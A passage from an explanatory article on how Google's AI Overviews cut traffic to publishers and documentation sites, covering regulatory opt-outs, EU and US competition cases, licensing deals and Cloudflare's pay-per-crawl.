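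Some companies have cut staff and blamed falling traffic. Business Insider laid off about a fifth of its employees in May 2025, but according to reporting that Abu-Fadel cites, its search traffic had been declining since 2022, two years before AI Overviews launched. Chegg, which sells homework help, announced in October 2025 that it would cut 45% of its jobs, citing AI and fewer visitors from Google. Its customers could also have ChatGPT do their homework without searching. AI is a plausible cause in both cases, and a larger one at Chegg, but neither case shows how many pages the web has lost because of AI Overviews alone.

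Documentation can lose its funding even when the product is doing well. Tailwind CSS is a free tool for styling web pages, and its makers sell related products that people discover while reading the documentation. In January 2026 its creator, Adam Wathan, wrote that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, although more people than ever were using Tailwind. Revenue was down by nearly 80%, and he had laid off three-quarters of the engineering team. Several companies then offered sponsorship.

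Wathan's explanation is that programmers now get Tailwind's instructions from AI. This fits Tailwind's rising use and falling visits better than the usual alternatives do, but it is one company's account, and the documentation is still online. Unlike an appliance maker, Tailwind gives its product away and needs the visitors.

### Opting out

Until recently, publishers could keep their pages out of AI Overviews only by methods that also made their ordinary Google results less useful. The *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed on 3 June 2026, orders Google to let publishers control how its generative AI uses their search content and to explain that use clearly. According to the law firm Steptoe, Google must also supply figures on how people engage with the content and take reasonable steps to credit its sources accurately.

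Google announced an opt-out the same day and plans to offer it worldwide. According to PPC Land, Google told the CMA that it needed the full nine-month implementation period to offer control over individual pages, which would delay that control until early 2027.

An opt-out gives a publisher control, but it may not bring back readers. If one repair site withdraws, Google can write the same overview from other sites, and people will still stop reading at the top of the page. The experiment gives a sense of the scale. Citations inside the overviews supplied about 7% of outside clicks on the affected searches:

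0.37 × 0.07 ≈ 0.03 clicks per search

A site that withdraws alone loses its share of those 0.03 clicks. Removing the overview would return 0.25 clicks per search to websites as a group, but that would require nearly every usable source to withdraw at once. For this reason, Radsch argues that letting publishers opt out one at a time will do little.

Some sites have more to lose than average. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of those features to test the effect. Its clicks from ordinary listings may have risen slightly, but it estimated that AI Overviews and AI Mode had been supplying about a fifth of its clicks from Google.

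### Competition cases

The European Commission opened a formal investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content for AI without paying them fairly or giving them a workable way to refuse. It has not yet decided. The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters report, says the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire over the summer asking whether they would use Google's AI search opt-out and what would influence their decision. Their replies could determine whether Google's offer is enough to settle the case.

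French publishers want regulators to act on AI Overviews, which Google did not launch in France until 22 July 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reports that five publishers' groups had sent the European Commission evidence of the effects by the end of October, and that a fine could reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue. Stanciuc (2026), in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, reports that a French press association has separately asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for the content.

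US courts have been less receptive. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had earlier ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, declined to order an opt-out because no publisher had testified, writing that there could be "no cure without evidence to support it". Agarwal and Sen's experiment came too late for that decision. Mehta has since dismissed antitrust claims by Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske Media, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers.

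The experiment alone would not have decided those cases. Agarwal and Sen stress that it shows a loss of traffic but does not establish a breach of competition law, which also depends on how a court defines the market and whether the company shut out rivals.

### Paying for content

Google says about 400 publishers, including The Washington Post, CNN and the Financial Times, have joined a pilot scheme to license news for its AI products. Abu-Fadel cites reports that Google is also testing payments for material in AI Overviews and AI Mode, on terms that are not public.

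Licensing can replace some advertising income, but not the subscribers a publisher gains when people visit. Agarwal and Sen also expect large publishers to negotiate better deals than small ones. A news group with hundreds of reporters has bargaining power, while the owner of a small hobby site may never get a reply. If many good publishers refuse to license their work, AI answers could also get worse.

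Charging for each automated visit might suit small sites better. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for millions of websites, began a trial called "pay per crawl". A site's owner sets a price for crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. A crawler that doesn't agree to pay receives an error message instead of the page. This works only if crawlers identify themselves honestly and their owners are willing to pay. It gives sites little leverage over Google, because Google collects pages for AI Overviews with its ordinary search crawler, and a site that blocks that crawler risks disappearing from search results.

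Elena Simperl, one of the King's College London researchers, says that AI developers' crawlers have pushed traffic to levels that Wikipedia's servers struggle to handle. The Wikimedia Foundation sells companies faster, more orderly access to Wikipedia's articles, and Google became the first paying customer in 2022.

That money helps run the servers, but it does not go to the editors, who are volunteers. Stack Overflow also signed agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024 to supply its archive, while the programmers who wrote the answers remained unpaid. If they contributed because other people read and voted on their work, a licence fee paid to the site's owner does not replace the readers and votes they have lost.
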